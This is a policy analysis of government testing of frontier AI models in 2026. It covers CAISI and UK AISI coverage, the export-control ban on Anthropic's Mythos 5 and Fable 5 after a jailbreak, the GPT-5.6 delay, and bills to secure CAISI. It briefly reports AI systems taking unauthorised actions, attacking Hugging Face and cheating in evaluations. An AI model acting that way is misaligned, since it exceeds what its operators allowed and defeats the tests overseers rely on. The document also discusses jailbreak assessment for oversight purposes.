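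Coverage of Chinese open-weight models grew, and CAISI published its results sooner after each release. It took 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking and 31 days for GLM-5.2. The two offices took only a week for Kimi K3, but that assessment was also the narrowest. American open-weight models received much less coverage. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only one that CAISI compared with DeepSeek's models.

Very little is known about models that companies use only internally. NIST did not name the unreleased models that CAISI had tested by May 2026 or say how many there were, so outsiders cannot tell whether this testing has since grown or shrunk.

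### Coverage by risk

Both offices have tested cyber capability throughout, using harder tests over time. In 2024 US AISI used 40 public capture-the-flag challenges. By 2026 CAISI was using 285 difficult ones, along with ExploitBench, and UK AISI was running complete attacks on simulated networks.

Governments have published much less about biology. The outside biology test results in GPT-5.6's system card come from SecureBio, a non-profit. SecureBio tested versions of Sol with the biological filters off and recorded the highest scores to date on several expert-level tests, including 68.3 per cent on one, about nine points above GPT-5.5.

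Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not cross its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". An independent government test result would be especially useful. CAISI or UK AISI may have one, but publishing the details could help someone build a weapon.

Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, developed a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with the American office and released it in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could serve good or harmful ends. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. These are Scale's results,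 and they do not show which models the government has tested for chemical risks.

The office also still publishes methods. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft guide to studying how much a model helps its users (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Such a guide can improve everyone's tests, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

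UK AISI has expanded its published work on loss of control. Its alignment and monitorability tests of GPT-5.6 and its findings on Mythos 5 go well beyond the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI has published research on a related problem, agents that cheat in evaluations, but its five reports on Chinese models have no section on loss of control.

Neither office seems to have published tests of leading models for bias against groups of people. Such tests were already rare before Britain dropped the subject in 2025. OpenAI ran its own fairness test on GPT-5.6, but there is no government result to compare it with.

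### How much the political changes explain

The AI Action Plan is a good explanation for the growth in tests of Chinese models. In July 2025 it directed CAISI to publish such evaluations. The first came out two months later, and NIST described it as a response to the plan. CAISI might have tested some of these models anyway because they were spreading quickly, with downloads of DeepSeek's models up nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. Without the plan, though, CAISI would have had less reason to score them for propaganda.

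The June instruction is a plausible reason for CAISI's absence from the GPT-5.6 card, and a comparison with UK AISI supports this explanation. The card has four sections on UK AISI, which would be unexpected if OpenAI had become less willing to work with governments or had cut back its reporting of outside tests. The cause is therefore probably in the United States. But between April and July, CAISI also got a new head, Trump signed the executive order on testing, and the White House intervened directly in the release of GPT-5.6. One pair of system cards is not enough to tell which of these changes, or the June instruction, led to CAISI's absence.

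According to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, CAISI has released none of its "regular safety assessments" since August. This gap is weaker evidence of a halt than it seems, because the assessments were never very regular. By 24 November 2026, 124 days had passed since the report on Kimi K3. An earlier gap, between the reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, lasted 140 days and came before any reported instruction to stop.

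A flat budget does not explain these sudden changes. CAISI had the same appropriation when it published its broad DeepSeek report and the narrower reports that followed. Rising costs might gradually force it to run fewer tests, but it brought back tests of hijacking and safeguards for GLM-5.2 after leaving them out of two reports.

Part of the contrast with Britain would exist without political interference. UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, so it should find more flaws. More frequent releases also reduce the share of models tested in both countries. An office that tests six models a year covers half of 12 releases but only a quarter of 24. Nobody outside CAISI can calculate its share, because NIST has not named most of the models CAISI tested.

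Developers' decisions also affect which models are assessed. UK AISI lost early access to Mythos 5.1 without any cut in its budget or mandate. Anthropic may have refused access because it had paused some outside cyber evaluations after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The company also offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, but it had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let UK AISI test it.

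The White House finished its unpublished framework for reviewing models in August, between the two releases. If the framework limits what companies may share with foreign governments, an American policy may have reduced British coverage. Neither Anthropic nor the administration has confirmed this. The Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that UK AISI was still working closely with Anthropic. Neither side has disclosed whether the institute will receive Mythos 5.1 later.

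## What governed releases when the testing office was bypassed

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to delay the public release of a model. CAISI tested these models, according to press reports and Anthropic, but other officials made the decisions. They invoked export-control law against Anthropic, made an informal request to OpenAI, and published no standard for either decision.

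### The ban on Mythos and Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff together spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards.

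Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the models.

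Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company described a 90-minute deadline that came without notice. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays Politico's reporting, describes Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick trying for about 24 hours to persuade the company to take the model down. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, who still advised the administration, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. The accounts conflict unless officials spent the earlier hours discussing the jailbreak without mentioning export controls.

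Lutnick's letter arrived just after 5 pm on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had turned off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the jailbreak led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including some of its older and weaker ones, and all of them could write that code. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new.

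The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the ban. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations due to get access to Mythos, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the order to China. The administration had earlier told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a contract dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the ban.

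These other motives may help explain why CAISI's tests mattered so little. CAISI can measure how well Fable's safeguards work, but officials cannot use that to determine whether Anthropic gave Mythos to the wrong telecoms company.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. Transformer reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while other officials insisted on different terms.

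On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, on the grounds that "appropriate safeguards" were in place (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). About 100 American organisations qualified, and the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed to a wider return (Capacity, *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

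By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable and future models", and to report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

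It is unclear which of these concessions mattered. The new classifier does not keep out foreign users, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that nobody had explained how Anthropic met the department's concern about them.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

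Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 statute that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

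To apply these rules to someone typing questions into Fable, the department needs three further steps:

1. The model, or what it produces, has to count as "technology" under export law.
2. Letting someone use the model has to count as "releasing" that technology.
3. Releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States has to count as exporting it to that person's home country.

The third step, known as the deemed-export rule, is established law. The second step is the hardest to defend because a user receives answers but never sees the model's parameters, and the bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

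The department could reply that access to a model amounts to release, because a foreign company can train a copy on enough of the model's answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can work backwards from it to something like its source code.

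Rozenshtein thinks the department has a better argument, which is that an answer that helps someone carry out a cyber-attack may itself be controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards reliably blocked such answers, which CAISI was well placed to test. Neither argument explains why a rule about particular countries' intelligence services should cover every foreigner.

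An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials since before the Anthropic ban. According to Axios, Sam Altman discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices asked for a limited release, and on 26 June OpenAI gave access to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

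OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this as a short-term step taken at the government's request and objects to making it "the long-term default". Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its own situation voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. No law required OpenAI to agree, but a rival had just lost its two newest models within hours, so refusing must have looked risky.

On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light" after further testing by CAISI, and that OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*). If the source is right, CAISI tested GPT-5.6, but OpenAI's system card leaves out the results.

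A White House official rejected the phrase "green light" and told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". A week earlier, Lutnick had posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The official was right about the June executive order, which authorises no licensing. But "approve" better describes what happened to Fable, because Anthropic could not lawfully offer it to foreigners until Lutnick withdrew the controls.

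### How much CAISI's tests counted

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Method | CAISI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Foreign nationals lose access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export-control letter | Apparently tested the model days earlier |
| 26 June | About 100 American organisations regain Mythos 5 | Second letter | Had held technical meetings with Anthropic |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | White House request | None reported |
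| 30 June | Controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 end | Third letter | Tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | OpenAI's decision after talks with officials | Did further testing, according to one source |

Transformer concludes that CAISI was "only peripherally involved" in these decisions. Its account of the talks over the ban names seven officials, none of them from CAISI. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities and met Anthropic's staff the following Monday, after the ban had begun.

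CAISI's findings also seem to have weighed against a ban. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought this of the old safeguards, the ban did not follow from their results. But this summary comes from Anthropic, which the test favoured, and CAISI has not published its own.

The tests may have had more influence on the return of the models. But when Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means a product reaches someone who should not have it. The bureau, which is separate from CAISI, may have used CAISI's results, but Lutnick did not mention them in the passage Fox Business quoted.

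### The senators ask for the standard

On 3 August the White House announced that its unpublished framework was finished. The same day, five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Bessent and Wiles. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the senators accepted that the security concerns may have been real but called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked nine questions and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days.

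The senators asked what standard and legal authority officials use to restrict a model, what role CAISI and the other agencies play, and whether a company can submit technical evidence or appeal. They also asked about changes that officials request informally while a company faces the threat of export controls, and how the government records them.

One of their questions was how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. During the ban, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. No known method can achieve this, so every leading model would fail that standard.

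Working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has proposed a more useful way to assess jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on four questions: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn it. Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first question because much weaker models could do the same things. Because companies benefit from low scores, someone else should check them.

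The senators worried mainly that customers would switch to Chinese models if Washington might cut off American ones without notice. They wrote that the share price of one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the ban, which is weak evidence because share prices rise for many reasons. They had a better example in the attack on Hugging Face, which the company investigated with a Chinese model because American models kept refusing its requests. Those refusals came from safeguards rather than the ban, but Anthropic had to adopt stricter safeguards as part of getting the ban lifted.

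### Who else checks new models

**Developers** test their own models first. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised AI chips to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, a tenth of CAISI's annual appropriation. UK AISI still found such jailbreaks in every round of its own testing. OpenAI also concluded, from a test it wrote and a threshold it set, that the model stayed below its "Critical" cyber level, partly because the model found flaws in two web browsers but did not build a complete working attack.

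**Private evaluators** work for developers under contract or by agreement. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. An embedded evaluator could watch a model develop over months, while a government office may see it only for the last few weeks. How much this helps will depend on who pays the evaluators, what they may publish and who can dismiss them. The Associated Press reported in November that the companies can limit the evaluators' access and dismiss them.

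The White House Accord of 29 September commits six companies to using independent auditors to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to try to prevent their tools from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", Hindustan Times reported. These promises address models that misbehave, such as those that attacked Hugging Face. They do less about misuse, because a model can work as its designers intended and still help a criminal. The Accord is voluntary, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies.

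**The Super Intelligence Force** coordinates policy and has no announced power to test models. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, Emil Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and federal personnel office head Scott Kupor. It reports directly to Trump and Wiles. Trump asked it to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and to keep the United States in the lead. If a test showed that a model was dangerous, keeping that lead could conflict with safety.

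The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies do not need its approval to launch a model, so the Commission may be examining one that people already use.

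Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. About seven models a year have recently taken the lead in capability, so several such models could be released between audits.

| Arrangement | Models covered | Risks | Can the developer refuse? | Who sees the findings? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Those officials name | In June, mainly cyber and foreign access | No, but it can sue | Officials and the developer | Yes, for foreign users |
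| Developer's own tests | Those the developer chooses | Those it chooses | It runs them itself | The developer; the public sees what it publishes | Only if the developer decides to |
| Hired or embedded evaluators | Those the developer opens to them | Those the two sides agree on | Yes | The developer; others if the terms allow | Only if the developer decides to |
| White House Accord | Systems of the six signatories | Unintended behaviour, including hacking | Yes | The auditor and the company; no public reporting rule announced | No |
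| Super Intelligence Force | No defined set | Policy study of cyber, biology and control | No testing duty announced | Trump and Wiles receive its reports | No power announced |
| European Commission | General-purpose models on the EU market, with stricter rules for the most powerful | Large-scale risks, including cyber, biological and loss of control | Not without risking a fine | The Commission and the developer | It can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
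| Illinois audits | None before 2028 | None before 2028 | Not once the duty applies | Nobody before 2028 | Annual audits may come after release |

### What none of them covers

No arrangement in the table gives an independent tester a legal right to examine every leading model before release. The Commission can compel access but does not review every launch. Embedded evaluators may see a model early enough, but only as long as the company allows it. The federal framework offers officials early access through a process that developers can decline to join.

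The gap is even bigger for models that companies use only internally, since EU duties mostly begin when a company offers a model to others. An export-control letter could apply to an internal model, as Lutnick's did by barring Anthropic's foreign employees, but officials would first have to know the model existed.

Evaluators also lack a standard way to test AI agents in real conditions. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they would miss a serious mistake made along the way. An auditor who follows the Accord still has no agreed method for finding such mistakes.

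No published rule required Lutnick to wait for test results before he imposed the ban, or to explain a decision that contradicted them. Even with more funding, CAISI would have had no formal way to make him consider its results.

### Whether these checks can replace a government tester

CAISI arguably matters less than it used to. Private firms can pay testers more and hire them faster. Embedded evaluators may see more of a model than CAISI does. European officials can compel cooperation, and companies often sell the same model in Europe and the United States, so Americans benefit when Europeans find faults. Amazon's researchers found the June jailbreak after government and private testers had spent weeks on Fable. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies use their own evaluators.

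The main objection to private checks is that a company can restrict or end most of them when they become inconvenient. An evaluator who depends on the company for income or access has a reason to keep quiet about a serious fault just before a launch. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argued that letting companies police themselves weakens independent checks on systems that can harm the public.

Developers can also refuse government testers, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. CAISI's access is just as voluntary, so its independence from company money is a better argument for keeping it. CAISI can draw on classified knowledge about foreign attackers that most private firms lack. European officials could eventually provide a similar check, but they can order a model off the market only in the EU, and they have no duty to help American agencies protect their networks.

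The dispute over Fable showed why this independence is useful. Anthropic was defending its own product, Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and the administration was already fighting the company in court. CAISI's evaluators had no commercial stake, though they worked for the department that had imposed the ban. The public learned the evaluators' view of the safeguards from Anthropic.

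## Proposals to protect a testing office from sudden change

Lutnick could ban Anthropic's models without waiting for CAISI's results partly because no statute gives CAISI a role in such decisions. Future of Life Institute's *AIARA vs FAIIA* (2024) compares two bills that members of Congress proposed that year to establish the office by statute. One would have named it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and the other the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. Neither became law, so the office had no statutory basis when Trump returned to power.

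The main proposal now is H.R. 9363, a House bill that would make CAISI much harder to abolish. But it would do little to prevent interventions like those of 2025 and 2026, because the commerce secretary would still appoint the director, publication would still be optional, and companies could still refuse testing.

### What H.R. 9363 would do

Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, with four colleagues on 18 June 2026 (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). He had given his reasons in January, saying it was unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency" (MeriTalk, *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*).

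The bill would give the office a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and keep it inside NIST. The text that went before the House science committee, House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would require its director to:

- make voluntary agreements with developers for classified or unclassified tests of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
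- evaluate American systems and those of foreign adversaries
- test and improve defences against jailbreaks, tampering, data leaks and similar attacks
- support NIST's laboratories in writing voluntary standards, and find out whether companies follow them
- compare American progress in AI with that of adversaries.

The office would also have 180 days to publish a definition of the systems it covers, in coordination with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and CISA. Companies could therefore read the criteria for which models are covered, whereas the threshold in the June executive order is classified.

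To help with recruitment, the bill would also let the commerce secretary ignore civil-service pay scales for up to 15 technical experts and pay them as much as the vice-president earns. Those 15 positions are fewer than half of the 34 new posts in NIST's 2027 request, although the secretary could hire other staff on normal terms.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 but expires five years after enactment. If Trump signed it in December 2026, it would lapse in December 2031, less than three months into fiscal 2032, the last year of authorized funding.

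Under the bill, the commerce secretary "may" conduct a study of moving the office out of NIST, but the study would consider only other places within the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that the bill "calls for a study," which overstates the provision, because a secretary who liked the present arrangement could choose not to order one.

The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June. Before the vote, according to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*, members added work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and assessments of trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves. The last addition is the closest the bill comes to addressing loss of control.

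Neither it nor the other AI bills the committee approved that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte said then that members could combine them into one bill for a December vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

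### The $100 million amendment

Obernolte thought $20 million was too little for so many duties and wanted to authorize $100 million a year. The committee's record lists his amendment 074, to raise the authorization to $100 million, as offered and withdrawn. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes him doing both at the meeting. These accounts contradict Transformer's report, based on two unnamed sources, that a procedural rule had stopped such amendments before anyone formally introduced them.

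Transformer may still be right about the rule, which would help explain the withdrawal. According to Transformer, a bill cannot authorize more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and CAISI's ceiling was $20 million. No other published account mentions this ceiling. But the science committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said that he supported a higher figure and that members should avoid undermining "future progress on the bill". His remarks would make sense if $100 million would have broken a rule.

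Obernolte gave a different reason, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed and that the answer would be clearer when the bill was ready for the floor. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap of 15 experts. Because he withdrew both amendments, no member had to vote against them. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum, FedScoop reported.

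Even if the amendment had passed, CAISI would not have had $100 million to spend, because an authorization provides no money by itself. If Congress authorized $100 million and appropriated $10 million, CAISI would get $10 million. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would establish the centre only if appropriated money is available, according to the text reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026).

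Congress already funds CAISI without an authorization, and the White House has requested more for 2027 than H.R. 9363 would authorize. Authorizing the lower amount could therefore hurt CAISI slightly by giving appropriators an argument for providing less.

### Licensed auditors, mandatory reviews and other bills

H.R. 9363 grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 270 pages that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

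The draft would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. CAISI would license private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. Companies that build frontier models would have to hire an auditor and give it enough access to their materials, and the auditor would report its findings to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The companies could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

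The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws, which Transformer reports left it with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors split it up and put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the under secretary of commerce who runs NIST would license auditors. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally, and companies could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

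In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

| Bill | What it would do | Who would test or audit | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Establish CAISI in law; authorize $20 million a year | CAISI, by agreement | Approved in committee, June 2026 |
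| Great American AI Act | Establish CAISI outside NIST; authorize $100 million a year | CAISI and the auditors it licenses | Discussion draft, since split up |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits of the largest developers and reports of incidents | Licensed auditors | In committee; under revision |
| American AI Security Act | Require government review before release | NSA | Introduced 10 November 2026 |
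| S. 3952 | Establish CAISI in law; set up test facilities | CAISI and other agencies, mostly voluntary | Introduced in the Senate |

The Senate bill, S. 3952, would also extend until 2035 NIST's power to hire technical experts on special terms, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would require audits of temporary fellows. The audits could reassure companies that fear a visiting expert will take their secrets to a competitor, but they might put off some of the people Kratsios wants for short tours of duty.

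Congress often attaches smaller bills to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. In November, members focused on adding limits on chip exports to China, and they have given no public sign that they plan to add a measure on CAISI.

### Establishment in law

If H.R. 9363 had been in force since the end of 2024, Lutnick would have needed Congress's approval to rename the office in June 2025 or to drop any of its legal duties. But much of the bill's content comes from Lutnick's list, including tests of adversaries' models and the emphasis on national security, so the bill would protect the mandate he wrote rather than the broader one he replaced.

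H.R. 9363 would also have kept the office testing, because under the bill the director "shall" conduct evaluations. In January 2026, Kratsios endorsed the plan to put CAISI into law and said the office should focus on standards. An administration that agreed with him could not end evaluations altogether under the bill, but it could cut them to a handful, since the bill sets no minimum.

A statute would not have protected staff from the dismissals of March 2025. NIST and the CHIPS programme both exist by law, yet 42 of the 73 people the Commerce Department dismissed worked in CHIPS offices or had been hired under the CHIPS Act.

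Nor would it have saved the duty to report large training runs, because H.R. 9363 contains nothing like it.

The bill might have made a difference in June 2026. It would require the White House to include CAISI's director in any interagency process on AI policy and let the director send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. Chris Fall could have cited these provisions to join the discussions before the Fable ban and present his staff's results. Officials could still have overruled him or argued that a few urgent phone calls were not an interagency process.

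The same provisions would do little about the White House's reported supervision of CAISI this autumn. Officials could not formally move the office out of NIST without Congress's approval, but they could still ask its staff to report to the White House informally.

### Money for several years

H.R. 9363 authorizes money for six years, but to give CAISI a secure budget, Congress would have to appropriate several years' money at once.

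With three-year funding, CAISI could have signed contracts in October 2025 instead of waiting for a budget that Congress finished in January, and the stopgap law of autumn 2026 would have mattered much less. An office with $60 million for three years could also buy computing time in bulk and offer an expert a three-year post without depending on the next budget.

A three-year funding guarantee would not have made the budget larger or made officials spend it. If Congress had passed one in 2024, it would probably have set the amount at $10 million a year, which is what CAISI got. NIST committed only three-quarters of its AI funds in fiscal 2025, and a longer deadline would have kept the rest available without making NIST spend it faster.

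A much smaller change would be for appropriators to give CAISI "no less than" $10 million instead of "up to" that sum, so that NIST's managers could not quietly shift the money elsewhere.

In June, Lofgren proposed another partial remedy, an amendment to authorize appropriations and the repayment of loans, but she withdrew it. The amendment could have spared CAISI from using future testing money to repay its $10 million technology loan.

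### Fixed terms for directors

A fixed term would have helped Collin Burns only if the law also limited the reasons for removing him. The FBI director has a ten-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. To prevent a removal like Burns's, which came after four days, Congress would have to allow dismissal only for causes such as misconduct or neglect of duty.

A limit on removing CAISI's director might not survive in court. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, ruling that it interfered with the president's control of the executive branch. CAISI's director has no enforcement powers and a much lower rank, so a court might rule differently, but that is not assured.

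H.R. 9363 includes none of these protections. It sets no fixed term for the director and requires only that the secretary appoint a qualified one within three months of enactment. That deadline applies once, so it would not have forced Lutnick to fill the vacancy Fall left in July 2026. A fixed term would not have kept Fall in the job if he wanted to leave. It would have been more useful to require the secretary to fill every vacancy within three months, or at least to explain the delay to Congress.

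Another approach is to divide the power to appoint an office's leaders. In July, the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) published the text of a bill that provides for a board whose members include the heads of NIST, CISA and the NSA, the Treasury secretary, and outside experts with no ties to AI developers. If CAISI had such a board, one official could not replace its whole leadership in a week. But the heads of all these agencies work for the president, so a determined White House could still impose the changes it wanted.

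### A duty to publish

A requirement to publish evaluations would have done the most to prevent the halt to public reports, but the leading bill, H.R. 9363, does not contain one. It says the director "may" publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". An early draft, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), at least required the office to publish its standards and guidelines, but the committee's later text dropped that requirement.

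The optional wording has some value because it gives the choice to the director rather than the White House. Fall could have cited it in June 2026 when officials told him to stop. But a director who can be dismissed at any time is unlikely to insist on a right he doesn't have to use.

The office also could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer. These promises encourage companies to share sensitive material. If read broadly, they could also let a company block publication of a bad result, because every score depends on access the company provided. Congress could avoid this by stating that the office's own findings do not count as the company's information.

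A workable rule might require CAISI to publish a short notice within 60 days of a model's release, giving the model's name, the risks tested and the main scores. The director could withhold a score that would help attackers, but would have to tell Congress in writing. Under this rule, CAISI would have kept publishing results on American models after June 2026. The list of risks tested would also have shown whether CAISI had stopped running censorship tests on Chinese models or had only stopped publishing the results.

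The annual report in H.R. 9363 has to cover the office's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and the state of competition with adversaries, but it does not have to list which models the office tested.

### Mandatory access to models

If Congress had put the 10²⁶ reporting rule into a statute in 2024, Trump could not have revoked it by executive order, and the government would have kept its early warning of models in development.

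Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information on training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check the models for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats. In most cases, a company could release its model only after following the NSA's recommendations.

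Gottheimer argued that private testers cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and security clearances. His bill would guarantee the government access to each model, but it would not protect CAISI, because the access would go to the NSA.

The bill also lets a company release its model if the government misses its deadline, which is a weakness when the testing office is short of staff. If the NSA has only enough evaluators to review two models at a time and three companies submit models in the same week, the third might reach the public without a full review. An administration that disliked the law could freeze hiring and let the deadlines pass, without asking Congress to repeal it.

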